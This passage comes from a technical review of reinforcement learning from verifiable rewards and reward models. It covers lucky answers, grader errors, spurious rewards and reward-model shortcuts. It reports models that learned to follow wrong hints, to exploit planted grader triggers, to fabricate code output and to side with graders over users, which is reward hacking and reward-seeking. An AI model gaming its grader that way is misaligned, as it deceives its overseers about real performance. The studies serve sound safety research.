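α is 0.6 and β is 0.33, so sound reasoning has a positive average advantage. But the first update raises the memorised response's score so much that every other response, including the sound one, becomes less probable. Sound reasoning can also benefit from being more common at the start. In the earlier example, it began three times as common as memorised answers, which would help it if each kind were a single response. A real language model has no separate score for each response, so neither calculation describes it exactly.

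### A model that learned to follow wrong hints

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* provides direct evidence that rewarding correct answers can spread a shortcut. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) trained a small Qwen2.5 model on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt mentioned that another person had suggested one of the options. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. They varied how often the hint was right during training, from 10% to 90%, and trained the model three times under each condition.

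They then gave each model 512 questions with wrong hints and measured how often changing the hint changed the answer to match it. Some models followed almost every wrong hint.

| Hints correct in training | Runs that came to follow almost every wrong hint |
|---|---|
| No hints | 0 of 3 |
| 10% | 0 of 3 |
| 25% | 0 of 3 |
| 50% | 1 of 3 |
| 75% | 2 of 3 |
| 90% | 2 of 3 |

With four options, a hint that is right 25% of the time is no better than chance, so the model had nothing to gain from following it. The run at 50% is more surprising because models trained without hints learned to answer 99% of the questions correctly, which means doing the arithmetic would have earned nearly twice the reward of following the hint.

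GRPO's comparison within groups probably explains how a poor shortcut can persist. All eight rollouts for a question see the same hint. If they all follow it, they are either all right or all wrong, so every advantage is zero. GRPO can favor arithmetic over the shortcut only when a rollout does the arithmetic correctly on a question with a wrong hint. The experiment used a model with only half a billion parameters and three runs per condition, so the exact proportions mean little, but it shows that a shortcut can take over even when sound reasoning would earn more reward.

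Soubki and colleagues describe such changes with the Price equation, which biologists use to follow a trait from one generation to the next. Let s measure how far a response shows some trait, such as agreeing with the hint, and let ω be the response's probability after an update divided by its probability before. The average level T of the trait then changes by

ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω Δs]

The covariance is positive if responses with the trait tend to become more probable. The last term covers changes in how a given response scores on the trait, and is zero for any trait a reader could judge from the text alone. For such traits, only the covariance matters, whether or not the trait helped earn the reward. Similarly, when the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev bred foxes for tameness, they also developed floppy ears.

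The theorem about sound reasoning is a special case. If s is 1 for a sound rollout and 0 for a flawed one, and ω increases linearly with the advantage, the covariance is proportional to p(1 − p)(α − β)/σ, which is positive exactly when α exceeds β. Because of the factor p(1 − p), a trait's frequency changes slowly when almost none or almost all of the responses show it, however much the trait raises the reward.

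In the hint experiment, the average change Soubki and colleagues calculated from the equation was within 0.016 of the change they measured. They also tracked 15 features in the hidden states of a larger Qwen model during training on school mathematics. Features associated with correct answers at the start generally strengthened, and those associated with wrong answers generally weakened, mostly within the first five of 20 updates. If some of the early correct answers are lucky, training could also strengthen features that belong to a shortcut.

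The equation is true by definition, so the close fit shows only that researchers can estimate its terms accurately from samples. Calculating ω requires the updated model, so the equation accounts for a change that has already happened and doesn't predict where training will lead.

### Which traits spread when training is varied

One remedy for a shortcut is to train on tasks where it fails. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) recall a well-known game-playing agent rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right end of the level, so the agent learned to run right instead of looking for the coin. Putting the coin in different places would make running right fail. Similarly, memorised answers do badly when a model trains on many different questions.

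*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. The researchers tested it on several training set-ups and models. The framework predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computation, also favours strategies that work across tasks. Some of these strategies are undesirable, such as reward-seeking, in which a model works out what its grader rewards and aims for that.

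A toy model in the forum post *Physics of RL* shows how this could happen. In each task, the trained model can either use a skill specific to that task or reason about the reward. Training strengthens each approach more the more it succeeds, and progress on one task partly carries over to similar ones. If reasoning about the reward gets more reward at first and carries over at least as well as the specific skills, then with enough different tasks it becomes the main approach, even if the model almost never used it at the start. The post calls several of its assumptions unrealistic, including that getting better at a task doesn't improve the model's performance on it when reasoning about the reward. Variety also strengthens useful general skills, such as arithmetic, that carry over between tasks and have nothing to do with pleasing a grader.

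The evidence that ordinary training produces reward-seeking is mixed. Højmark and colleagues took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run without safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and that its users or developers wanted another. Later versions sided more with the grader. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried a similar experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after RLVR, and did not find the effect. The models differ in many ways, including how their developers trained them, so the second result doesn't refute the first, but it is a reason not to assume that every RLVR run has this effect.

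A reward-seeking model's correct answers are a difficult kind of lucky output. The model may solve the problem without any invalid step in its reasoning, but its answers don't show that it would do the same work if it believed the grader wanted something else.

### Does the training produce new reasoning?

The theorem predicts that RLVR will make sound reasoning more common. Whether RLVR also lets a model solve problems it could not solve before is a separate question, and lucky answers have made it harder to answer.

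The usual measure is Pass@K, the probability that at least one of K sampled responses is correct. If researchers sample G responses to a question and C are correct, they estimate it as

Pass@K = 1 − (number of ways to choose K wrong responses) / (number of ways to choose any K responses)

In 2025, Yang Yue and colleagues compared a range of RLVR-trained models with their base models. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts per question (K) grew. Yue and colleagues proposed that the base model already contains all the correct lines of reasoning, and that RLVR makes the model find them more reliably while narrowing the range of problems it can solve. For example, suppose a question counts as solved if at least one attempt is correct. A base model that gets every question right 5% of the time then scores 5% with one attempt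 and over 99% with a hundred. A trained model that always solves 70% of the questions and never the rest scores 70% whether it gets one attempt or a hundred.

Wen and colleagues object that many attempts give a model many chances to be lucky. Answers on the AIME, an American mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A program that picked one at random each time would have a 64% chance of being right at least once in 1,024 attempts. Language models can do better by ruling out implausible numbers, or by making errors that happen to cancel.

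One AIME question concerns rhombuses whose corners lie on a hyperbola and whose diagonals cross at the origin. The base model Qwen2.5-32B wrongly assumed the rhombus was a square, then treated the point where the diagonals cross as a point on the hyperbola. It still arrived at the correct answer, 480, so Pass@K counts the question as solved.

Wen and colleagues therefore propose CoT-Pass@K, which counts a response only if both the answer and the chain of thought (the written reasoning) are correct. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version that other researchers had trained on about 17,000 problems using a variant of GRPO. The gap between the models varied by test.

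| Test | Result with CoT-Pass@K |
|---|---|
| AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 | Trained model clearly ahead at every K up to 1,024 |
| MATH-500 and AMC23 | Less pronounced, because the base model also solves the problems given enough attempts |
| Minerva | No improvement from training |

The gap was widest on AIME 2025, which appeared after the base model's training data ended, so the model could not have memorised its solutions. Minerva includes many physics problems and free-form answers, while the training problems were all mathematics with whole-number answers.

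In the first version of their paper, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) concluded that RLVR could improve correct reasoning "for all values of K". The later, published version limits the clear result to certain tests. It also reports that when the starting model had already learned from a stronger model's reasoning, RLVR gave no distinct advantage in mathematics at large K, even when measured by CoT-Pass@K.

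The result also depends on the judge. Grading so many responses by hand would have cost too much, so the researchers had an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model check each one three times. They calculated the score under three rules, which required one, most or all of the checks to approve the reasoning. Because the checks come from one model reading the same text, they will often make the same mistake. If they were independent and each wrongly approved a flawed response 10% of the time, all three would do so only 0.1% of the time.

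A large K gives the judge more chances to approve flawed reasoning, just as it gives the model more chances to reach the right answer by luck. Suppose a base model reaches the right answer by flawed reasoning once in a thousand attempts, and the judge approves 10% of those responses. Over 1,024 attempts, there is about a 10% chance that CoT-Pass@K will count the question as solved.

The judge could also be too strict with the base model. It is instructed to count missing steps and incomplete justification as errors, so it might fail a short solution with the right idea but pass a longer one. Wen and colleagues partly addressed this by reading cases in which the judge rejected all of the base model's few correct answers, and they agreed with the judge about the critical errors. Their check makes it less likely that the judge unfairly rejected the base model's work on the AIME, but it doesn't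 show how often the judge approved flawed reasoning by the trained model.

Another of their experiments relies less on the judge. They trained fresh copies of the base model to imitate responses from different stages of RLVR and tested the copies on new problems. Copies trained on responses from later stages did better, and those trained on the final model's responses nearly matched its accuracy. This was true even when the judge had found errors in the responses. A response with one invalid step may still consist mostly of good reasoning, but the judge labels each response only as sound or flawed.

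Results on programming don't depend on the judge. A program that passes its tests is harder to guess than a three-digit number, although it may still contain a bug. Wen and colleagues found that an RLVR-trained model stayed ahead of its starting model on ordinary Pass@K for most versions of LiveCodeBench, a collection of competitive programming problems. In a second comparison, the difference at large K came only from medium and hard problems.

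Training for longer may also matter. Mingjie Liu and colleagues, also in 2025, found tasks that the trained model solved every time but a small base model never solved, however often they sampled it. Luck in the base model can't explain that difference, though a shortcut in the trained model might. According to Wen and colleagues, Liu and colleagues acknowledged some loss of capacity as measured by Pass@K.

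Together, these results make the strongest form of Yue and colleagues' hypothesis doubtful, because RLVR seems to extend what some models can solve. But they don't show that it usually does, and on several of the mathematics tests the main benefit was still a higher chance of success on the first attempt.

### Giving each step its own credit

Token-level and step-level methods estimate which parts of the response helped, instead of giving every token the same advantage. A common approach measures the rollout rate, the share of continuations from a given point that reach the right answer, before and after each step, and credits the step with the change.

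Step-level credit can penalize some mistakes that GRPO reinforces. Suppose a mistake lowers the success rate of rollouts from 60% to 10%, but the model corrects it and reaches the right answer. GRPO would reinforce the mistake and the correction equally, while step-level credit would give the mistake −0.5 and the correction +0.9.

The method works much less well if a second mistake cancels the first, because the second mistake then gets the +0.9. An invalid step that leads to the correct answer by itself also gets positive credit. If a pupil simplifying 16/64 has a 50% chance of success before crossing out the sixes, and is certain to write 1/4 afterwards, crossing them out gets +0.5. GRPO would have spread the credit over the whole response, whereas the finer method concentrates it on the invalid step.

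Researchers have mostly tested whether finer credit assignment improves accuracy. In 2024, Amirhossein Kazemnejad and colleagues introduced VinePPO, which estimates the value of each step by restarting the model from that step. They compared it with PPO, an older method that trains a second network to predict the reward from each point. VinePPO did better on two sets of mathematics problems and needed up to nine times fewer updates, although each update requires many extra continuations.

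In 2025, Shenzhi Wang and colleagues tried an approach that needs less compute, updating only the 20% of tokens where the model was least certain what to write next. This beat updating every token by 11 points on AIME 2025 for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, but made little difference for an 8-billion-parameter one. Each of these tokens still receives the advantage of the whole rollout, so a lucky answer reinforces them as before. Both studies measured success by final answers, so it is unclear whether the models gained more from sound steps or from steps that merely led to the right number.

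## Wrong outputs that the grader accepts

Real graders make mistakes, although the formulas for policy-gradient training assumed that the grader is always right about the final answer. When a grader accepts a wrong output (a grader false positive), the luck is in the check rather than the reasoning. When it rejects a correct output, the mistake is a false negative. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a rule-based checker that marks 12/36 wrong because the answer key has 1/3.

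Different graders tend to make different mistakes. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that on one set of mathematics problems, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones. A language model grading the same set rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. Test suites also tend to accept too many wrong programs, for the same reasons that coincidental correctness occurs in debugging.

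### Why random errors mostly slow training

Let FPR be the share of wrong outputs that a grader accepts and FNR the share of right outputs that it rejects. Suppose the errors are random, so that the chance of a mistake depends only on whether the output is right. A right output then earns a reward of 1 with probability 1 − FNR, and a wrong one with probability FPR. The gap between their expected rewards is

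J = (1 − FNR) − FPR = 1 − FPR − FNR

J, known as Youden's index, is 1 for a perfect grader, about 0.90 for the rule-based checker above and about 0.50 for the language model.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, show that under GRPO the average advantage of right outputs exceeds that of wrong ones by J/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. This is the earlier formula for sound and flawed reasoning, (α − β)/σ, applied to right and wrong answers. When the grader makes random errors, it rewards a sound rollout with probability FPR + αJ and a flawed one with probability FPR + βJ, so the gap between them shrinks from α − β to J(α − β). With α = 0.9 and β = 0.25, as before, the language-model grader would cut the gap from 0.65 to about 0.33.

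When J is positive, right outputs have a higher average advantage than wrong ones. At J = 0 the reward favours neither, and below 0 training favours wrong outputs. Rad and colleagues model training as a competition between kinds of response. They conclude that, if J is positive, the share of wrong outputs eventually falls towards zero whatever the error rates, so noise affects only the speed of learning. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on Python problems with random errors added to the rewards. Accuracy on new problems rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative.

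The speed depends on σ as well as J, and the errors change both. The table gives the average advantage gap for three graders, assuming a large group of rollouts. Both imperfect graders have a J of 0.7.

| Share of rollouts that are right | Perfect grader | Rejects 30% of right outputs | Accepts 30% of wrong outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.33 | 2.74 | 1.45 |
| 50% | 2.00 | 1.47 | 1.47 |
| 90% | 3.33 | 1.45 | 2.74 |

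The rarer correct outputs are, the more damage false positives do relative to false negatives. This may explain why two studies seem to disagree about which error is worse. In Rad and colleagues' programming experiments, accuracy reached only 20.8% even with clean rewards. At the same J of 0.3, it was 14.6% when the reward errors were mostly false positives and 16.0% when they were mostly false negatives. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* found that false negatives lowered accuracy faster, but it used school mathematics problems, which models probably answer correctly more often.

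That paper also found that sampling many more rollouts per question did not recover the accuracy lost to noise. A delay can look like a permanent loss if training ends before the model catches up. In Rad and colleagues' equations, the share of wrong outputs late in training falls as 1/t² if the grader never rejects a right output, but only as 1/t if it sometimes does. Cutting that share to a hundredth of its value then takes 100 times as many steps, rather than 10 times as many.

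Tolerance for noise also varies between models. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which a Qwen model reached 72.0% on a mathematics test after the researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% without noise. A Llama model collapsed when they reversed 30%, although J was still 0.4.

If the error rates are known, the backward correction proposed by Cai and colleagues can make the reward accurate on average. It subtracts the FPR from the reward and divides the result by J. With an FPR of 0.2 and an FNR of 0.1, J is 0.7, so an accepted output gets 0.8/0.7 = 1.14 and a rejected one gets −0.2/0.7 = −0.29. Right outputs then average exactly 1 and wrong ones exactly 0. Like the correction for guessing in multiple-choice tests, this fixes the average without identifying which outputs were lucky, so every accepted output still gets the same reward.

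### When the model can trigger the error

Many grader errors are systematic, meaning they depend on some property of the output, such as its format or a particular word. A model can learn to produce that property. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested the effects of errors by planting them in an otherwise perfect grader.

Egashira and colleagues trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, to add and subtract a few decimal numbers, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They trained each model for 500 steps with four rollouts per question. They chose a difficulty at which both models started at about 20% accuracy and reached about 90% when trained with a perfect grader. Because they could always compute the right answer, they could track true accuracy separately from the reward.

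They distinguished four outcomes. In the ideal case, the grader makes almost no errors. In a delay, accuracy lags behind the ideal curve but ends near it. In a plateau, accuracy improves but stops well short of the ideal curve, and in a collapse it eventually falls. The table shows accuracy on new questions after training.

| Planted error | Qwen | OLMo | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% | Ideal |
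| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% | Delay |
| Rejects a random 50% of right answers | 84.1% | 80.0% | Delay |
| Rejects right answers that use a common formula marker | 85.2% | 93.0% | Delay |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% | Plateau |
| Accepts any output containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% | Plateau |
| Accepts any output containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% | Collapse |

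OLMo's result with random false negatives is rather low if the noise only delayed learning, which again suggests that random noise can hurt performance when training time is limited.

Systematic false negatives did little lasting harm because the models learned to avoid them. In an extreme test, the grader rejected every answer written in English. Qwen switched to Chinese, while OLMo added repetitive English words that confused the language detector. Both then improved at arithmetic.

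The two trigger words had different effects because the model used them in different kinds of answer. With "Certainly", the model began with the word and then did mostly correct arithmetic. Once nearly every output contained the word, whole groups earned the same reward and learning stopped. With "python", the model wrote Python-like code and then made up the result of running it. For the sum above, whose answer is 79.637, one such output gave −33.0534. Training reinforced this behaviour, and the model worked out sums less often.

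Egashira and colleagues measure the difference with conditional advantage. For a trigger t, they take all the outputs S_t that contain it and average the advantages A* that a perfect grader would have given them:

C(t) = (1/|S_t|) × (sum of A* over the outputs in S_t)

Suppose a group has two right outputs, with advantages of +1, and two wrong ones, with advantages of −1. If the trigger appears in both right outputs and one wrong one, its conditional advantage is (1 + 1 − 1)/3 ≈ 0.33. A positive value means outputs with the trigger tend to be better than average.

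To test the measure, they trained OLMo 51 more times, each time with a different three-word trigger phrase. Four of these runs showed the pattern.

| Trigger phrase | Share of outputs at the start | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 72% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

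The phrases "to the result" and "reason step by" were about equally common at the start, but "to the result" led to a plateau, while "reason step by" led to a collapse in which the model endlessly repeated its instructions. The rarer "let me verify" did almost no harm. Correct arithmetic also earned full reward, and it apparently spread before the phrase could.

The starting error rate is therefore a poor guide to how much damage a grader does. A grader that accepted a random half of all wrong answers did far less damage than one that accepted only wrong answers containing "python", which were rare at first. In another test, Egashira and colleagues halved the range of near misses that the grader accepted, keeping only those on one side of the right answer. This lowered the starting error rate but also reduced final accuracy, especially for OLMo, probably because the reward now pushed answers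 in one direction.

Like β for memorised answers in the previous section, J fails as a predictor here because it is an average. The grader accepts every wrong output that contains "python" and no other wrong outputs. While the word is rare, J is close to 1, even though a wrong output with the word gets the same reward as a right one. As the word becomes more common, FPR rises towards 1 and J falls towards 0. Rad and colleagues allow for error rates that change during training, but their formula still treats all wrong outputs at a given moment alike.

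The outcome also depends on the model and on how reliably the trigger works. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python" during training, so the same faulty grader had no effect on it. The two original models no longer exploited "python" when it worked only half the time.

The main pattern held across three random seeds and in a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model. Using a perfect grader on every tenth step made the plateaus temporary, but preventing the collapse required using it on every second step. Even then, the models usually kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct arithmetic.

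### Weak tests that did little measurable harm

Egashira and colleagues planted their errors, whereas Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied errors already present in MBPP, a collection of short Python problems with about three tests each. An extended version, MBPP+, adds about 105 tests per problem.

Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen coding model on 250 problems, rewarding one group of runs for passing the original tests and the other for passing the extra, harder ones. Everything else was the same, with five runs of 400 steps in each group. Zhang had registered the main comparison in advance, including the rule that a loss below 1.5 percentage points would be acceptable.

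On 292 problems not used in training, scored with the harder tests, the models trained on the harder tests scored only 0.20 points higher than those trained on the original tests. The upper bound on the gap was 0.75 points. The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, but this had no visible effect on scores for new problems.

The small gap offers limited reassurance because training had little effect in either group. Both groups improved by 2.3 to 2.9 points on new MBPP problems and by 1.6 to 1.7 points on a second set, so a loss of 0.75 points would be a sizeable part of the gain.

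Zhang also examined all 2,821 rewarded programs that had passed the original tests and failed the harder ones. Of these, 47.57% were really wrong, with a 95% interval from 36.4% to 60.5%. In most of the others, the problem was something else, such as an extra test that rejected correct code or used an invalid input, so failing a stricter test is imperfect evidence of a bug. The first version of the audit had put the share of wrong programs at 68.84%.

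The models could have learned to exploit the weak tests, or they could simply have kept making errors that the tests happened to accept. Several findings favour the second explanation:

- False positives made up 14.5% of rewarded outputs in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last.
- On the problem that produced the most persistent false positives, all 55 wrong programs were different, so the model had not settled on one trick.
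- Untrained models already made the same characteristic errors. Among their programs that passed only the weak tests, these errors were at least as common as after training in 9 of 11 cases.

Because the errors existed before training, Zhang could predict on which problems they would earn rewards. The untrained model wrote 16 programs for each problem, and Zhang measured what share of the programs that passed the original tests failed the harder ones. This share had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the share of false positives among rewarded outputs during training.

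Two other model families gave similar results on the training side, with 45.37% and 62.78% of the false positives actually wrong. Zhang then trained both for 800 steps and again saw no increase in exploitation, although the test could easily have missed a modest increase for the Llama model. These were all small models working on short problems, and larger models might find exploits that these did not.

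### Why the two experiments can both be right

In Egashira and colleagues' experiment, one word worked on every question, and each time it earned a reward, the update made it more likely on all the other questions too. In Zhang's experiment, a weak test suite accepted particular wrong programs on a particular problem. Programs that don't handle an empty list may pass the tests for one problem and fail those for the next, so this mistake earns rewards less reliably than correct programs, which usually pass on every problem.

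One of Egashira and colleagues' tests supports this explanation. The grader in this test accepted any output whose length fell within a certain range. The error was systematic, but the models had difficulty controlling output length, and most runs showed only a delay. Wider ranges, which are easier to hit, produced something closer to a plateau.

Gupta and Joshi conclude from the studies they survey that the harm depends less on how often a grader errs than on whether the model can find and reproduce the error. They also describe models exploiting errors that nobody introduced on purpose. In one case, a language-model judge tended to approve responses that opened like reasoning, and 94% of the trained model's outputs became the words "Thought Process:". A low error rate on a fixed set of answers would not rule out such a result.

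### Gains from random and wrong rewards

A grader that ignores the output and tosses a coin accepts half of the right outputs and half of the wrong ones, so J is 0. The theory of random errors predicts that a model trained with this grader should not systematically improve. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) found that one model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, did. They trained it with five kinds of reward, starting from 49.4% accuracy on the MATH-500 test.

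| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 points |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 points |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 points |
| A coin toss | 21.4 points |
| Any answer in the requested box | 13.8 points |

The effect largely disappeared in other families. Llama and OLMo models mostly gained little or got worse with random or wrong rewards.

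Shao and colleagues traced much of the gain to the model's existing tendency to write Python code in its answers, although it could not run the code. Before training, 65% of its answers contained code, and 60.9% of those were correct, compared with 28.0% of the rest. Training raised the share with code above 90%, even with random rewards. Making the model begin its answers with "Let's solve this using Python" raised accuracy to 64.4% without training.

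Qwen2.5-Math improved when Shao and colleagues rewarded every response containing the word "python". In Egashira and colleagues' terms, Python had a positive conditional advantage for this model. The same reward caused a collapse in Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic task, where the models invented the output of their code. Whether such a reward helps or hurts depends on what the model does when it writes code.

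Shao and colleagues' main explanation for how random rewards can favour a habit is clipping, which the revised version of their paper emphasizes. Clipping in GRPO limits how much a token's probability can rise relative to its old value. With a limit of 20%, a token can go from 60% to 72%, but a token at 1% can reach only 1.2%. They argue that this favours behaviour that is already common. In their experiments, random rewards raised accuracy with clipping, while accuracy in runs without it went up or down by chance.

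The effect of rewarding wrong answers needs another explanation. Shao and colleagues suggest that many of the wrong answers were close to the right ones, so the responses that reached them contained mostly good reasoning. The model also had to state an answer clearly to earn any reward.

However, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) calculate in *Exploration vs Exploitation* that the direct effect of clipping is too small to provide a useful learning signal. In their account, clipping makes the model's outputs less varied, which does not by itself make them more accurate. They also report gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models, which would mean that such gains are not limited to Qwen-Math.

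Another explanation is that the model had seen the test. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues that training brought out memorised answers. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary of its evidence, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest of a MATH-500 problem from the first 60% in 54.6% of cases, while a Llama model managed 3.8%. On a new test that neither could have memorised, only correct rewards gave stable gains. Similarly, Shao and colleagues found that correct rewards had a clear advantage on AIME 2025, which was too recent for the models to have memorised, while the other rewards changed accuracy by between −0.4 and 4.5 points.

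*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looks for the mechanism inside the model and identifies layers that seem to switch it from reasoning to recall. However, it counts a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. That assumes part of the conclusion, since the model might also have started reasoning better or formatting its answer properly.

The starting score may also have been misleadingly low. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up post by the same researchers, reports that adding meaningless placeholder text to the prompt improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B's performance by 19.4% without any training. Some of the gain from random rewards may therefore have come from undoing the effect of a poor prompt. Chen and colleagues also cite Oertell and colleagues, who found that random rewards did not reliably help and attributed the reported gains partly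 to how researchers measured them.

A further problem with claims about wrong rewards is that some of the "wrong" answers may be right. The investment firm Bridgewater (2026) blames such contamination for an earlier finding that training on entirely incorrect answers reduced performance by only 5%. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which 16.4% of the supposedly wrong answers proved correct when checked. Training only on answers that were actually wrong lowered scores by an average of 9.8 points across five mathematics tests.

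Memorisation and the existing tendency to write code together probably account for much of the effect in Qwen2.5-Math, but they do not explain why random rewards would strengthen either one. The evidence on clipping is still mixed.

### What a training gain shows about credit

Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with correct rewards raised its accuracy by 29.1 points, but rewards assigned by coin toss raised it by 21.4 points without any information about which answers were right. The larger gain alone therefore doesn't show that correct rewards taught the model which reasoning works. A gain is better evidence that the reward identified good answers if random rewards fail to produce it in the same model. Random rewards mostly failed to produce gains in Shao and colleagues' experiments with Llama and OLMo.

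Accuracy can also improve while the grader increasingly credits the wrong behaviour. In the "Certainly" experiment, Qwen's accuracy rose from 20.6% to 64.3%. A better grader would have raised it to 85.6%, but without that comparison the training would look successful. Gupta and Joshi recommend comparing the training reward with the reward from a trusted grader, and testing more than one model family on questions written after the models' training cutoffs.

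Even these comparisons measure the result of training, not how it assigned credit. In Zhang's main experiment, every rewarded program was a false positive in 11.9% of the groups with at least one rewarded program, so all the positive credit in those groups went to programs that failed the harder tests. Accuracy on new problems barely differed between the two kinds of training, and Zhang found the misplaced credit only by checking the rewarded programs.

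## Learning rewards and policies from outcomes shaped by luck

An automatic check can grade a sum or a program, but not a summary or a piece of advice. For tasks that can't be checked automatically, developers usually train a second model, called a reward model, on people's choices between pairs of responses. A response may win a comparison because it is better, because it is longer, or because it contains a risky guess that happened to be right, but the training data records only that it won.

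### From comparisons to a reward

A reward model gives each response a score, r. The usual way to link scores to choices is the Bradley-Terry model:

P(B preferred to A) = exp(r(B)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

If the scores are equal, the probability that B is preferred is 50%. It rises to 73% if B leads by 1 and to 88% if B leads by 2. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible by minimizing the average of −ln P(chosen preferred to rejected).

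Only the difference between the two scores matters, so any feature that winners tend to have and losers tend to lack can earn a higher score. Suppose people judge 100 pairs of answers on accuracy alone, and the more accurate answer is also the longer one in 90 pairs. A reward model that measures only length will rank those 90 pairs correctly. It will do equally well on new pairs from the same source, so testing on them won't reveal the shortcut. But a language model trained on this reward can raise its score by making its answers longer without making them more accurate.

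### Accurate reward models, failed robots

The first controlled evidence of this problem came from simulated robots. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) used three tasks: reaching a target, feeding a patient with a spoon and scratching an itch. They generated preferences from a known reward function so they could compare the learned reward with the true one. For each task, they trained a small network on 52,326 comparisons, then used it as the reward to train a policy, the rule the robot uses to choose its actions.

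| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new pairs | Robot's success, learned reward | Robot's success, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In all three tasks, the learned reward was higher for the failed policy than for the good one. Reinforcement learning had therefore optimized the learned reward successfully, and the policy failed because that reward was wrong.

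In the feeding task, the spoon nearly always approached the patient's mouth from the front, so moving it further back usually brought it closer to the mouth. The reward model learned to score the direction of movement instead of the distance to the mouth. The trained robot moved the spoon towards the back of the patient's head and sometimes behind it. In the reaching task, the robot folded its arm and spun, because high speed and high reward were slightly correlated in the training data.

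Removing irrelevant inputs such as joint speed greatly improved the reaching robot. It did not help with feeding, where the shortcut used the position of the spoon relative to the mouth, which the reward model needed. In one version of the feeding task, hiding a relevant input, the food, from the reward model reduced success from 97.3% to 4.0%, although a robot with the same limited view reached 99.0% when trained on the true reward.

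Test accuracy was a poor predictor of policy quality throughout these experiments, and a reward model could rank nearly every test pair correctly yet still be useless as a training target. Adding noise to the simulated choices made the policies much worse while accuracy on new pairs stayed high, and some reward models with a validation accuracy of 99.5% produced worse policies than others with 98.5%. The experiments used small networks trained on simulated preferences, so the failure rates are weak evidence about language models.

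### Length, style and wording

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) distinguishes causal attributes that determine how good a language model's answer is, such as factuality and relevance, from spurious attributes that only happen to correlate with people's preferences, such as length and formatting.

*UNMASK* (2026) reports several surface patterns that predict which response wins. In mathematics, responses containing "step by step" had 3.75 times the odds of winning. In comparisons of factuality, responses with Markdown section headings had 2.83 times the odds. But the direction can vary. In a subset designed to be length-neutral, responses much longer than the prompt were more likely to lose.

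Length is also hard to classify as simply spurious. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence that reward rises with length when the extra words carry real information, and that the relationship flattens beyond about 100 tokens. Removing every effect of length would therefore discard some legitimate credit. The paper also warns that correcting one bias can redirect training towards another. In work it cites, training a language model to exploit just one of a reward model's biases, towards either length or flattery, made the language model worse on both.

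A reward model's design also affects which shortcuts it learns. An explicit reward model adds a small scoring layer to a language model and computes the score from the hidden state for the whole response. An implicit reward model has no scoring layer. Its reward depends on how much training has raised the probability of the response:

r(response) = β × ln(probability now / probability before training)

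Here β is a fixed scaling constant, unrelated to the success rate β used earlier.

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trained explicit and implicit reward models to prefer responses that agreed with a statement over responses that disagreed, using four responses of each type. Both kinds of model ranked these responses perfectly, even for new statements. When the researchers paraphrased the responses, the explicit models were still always right, but the implicit models were right only about 2% of the time.

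A score of 2% is far below chance, so the implicit models had almost completely reversed the preference. Razin and colleagues attribute this to words competing for probability. Raising the probability of "yes" lowers the probability of other words that could have appeared in its place, including its synonyms. Similarly, lowering the probability of "no" raises the probability of its synonyms. Their mathematical analysis assumes that the hidden states stay fixed, but the effect also appeared in experiments that trained the whole model.

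The differences were smaller on ordinary preference data. The table shows the average accuracy of six language models with up to 8 billion parameters.

| Trained on | Tested on | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | New chat responses | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | Paraphrased or translated chat responses | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
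| Mathematics | New responses from the same collection | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | A different mathematics collection | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

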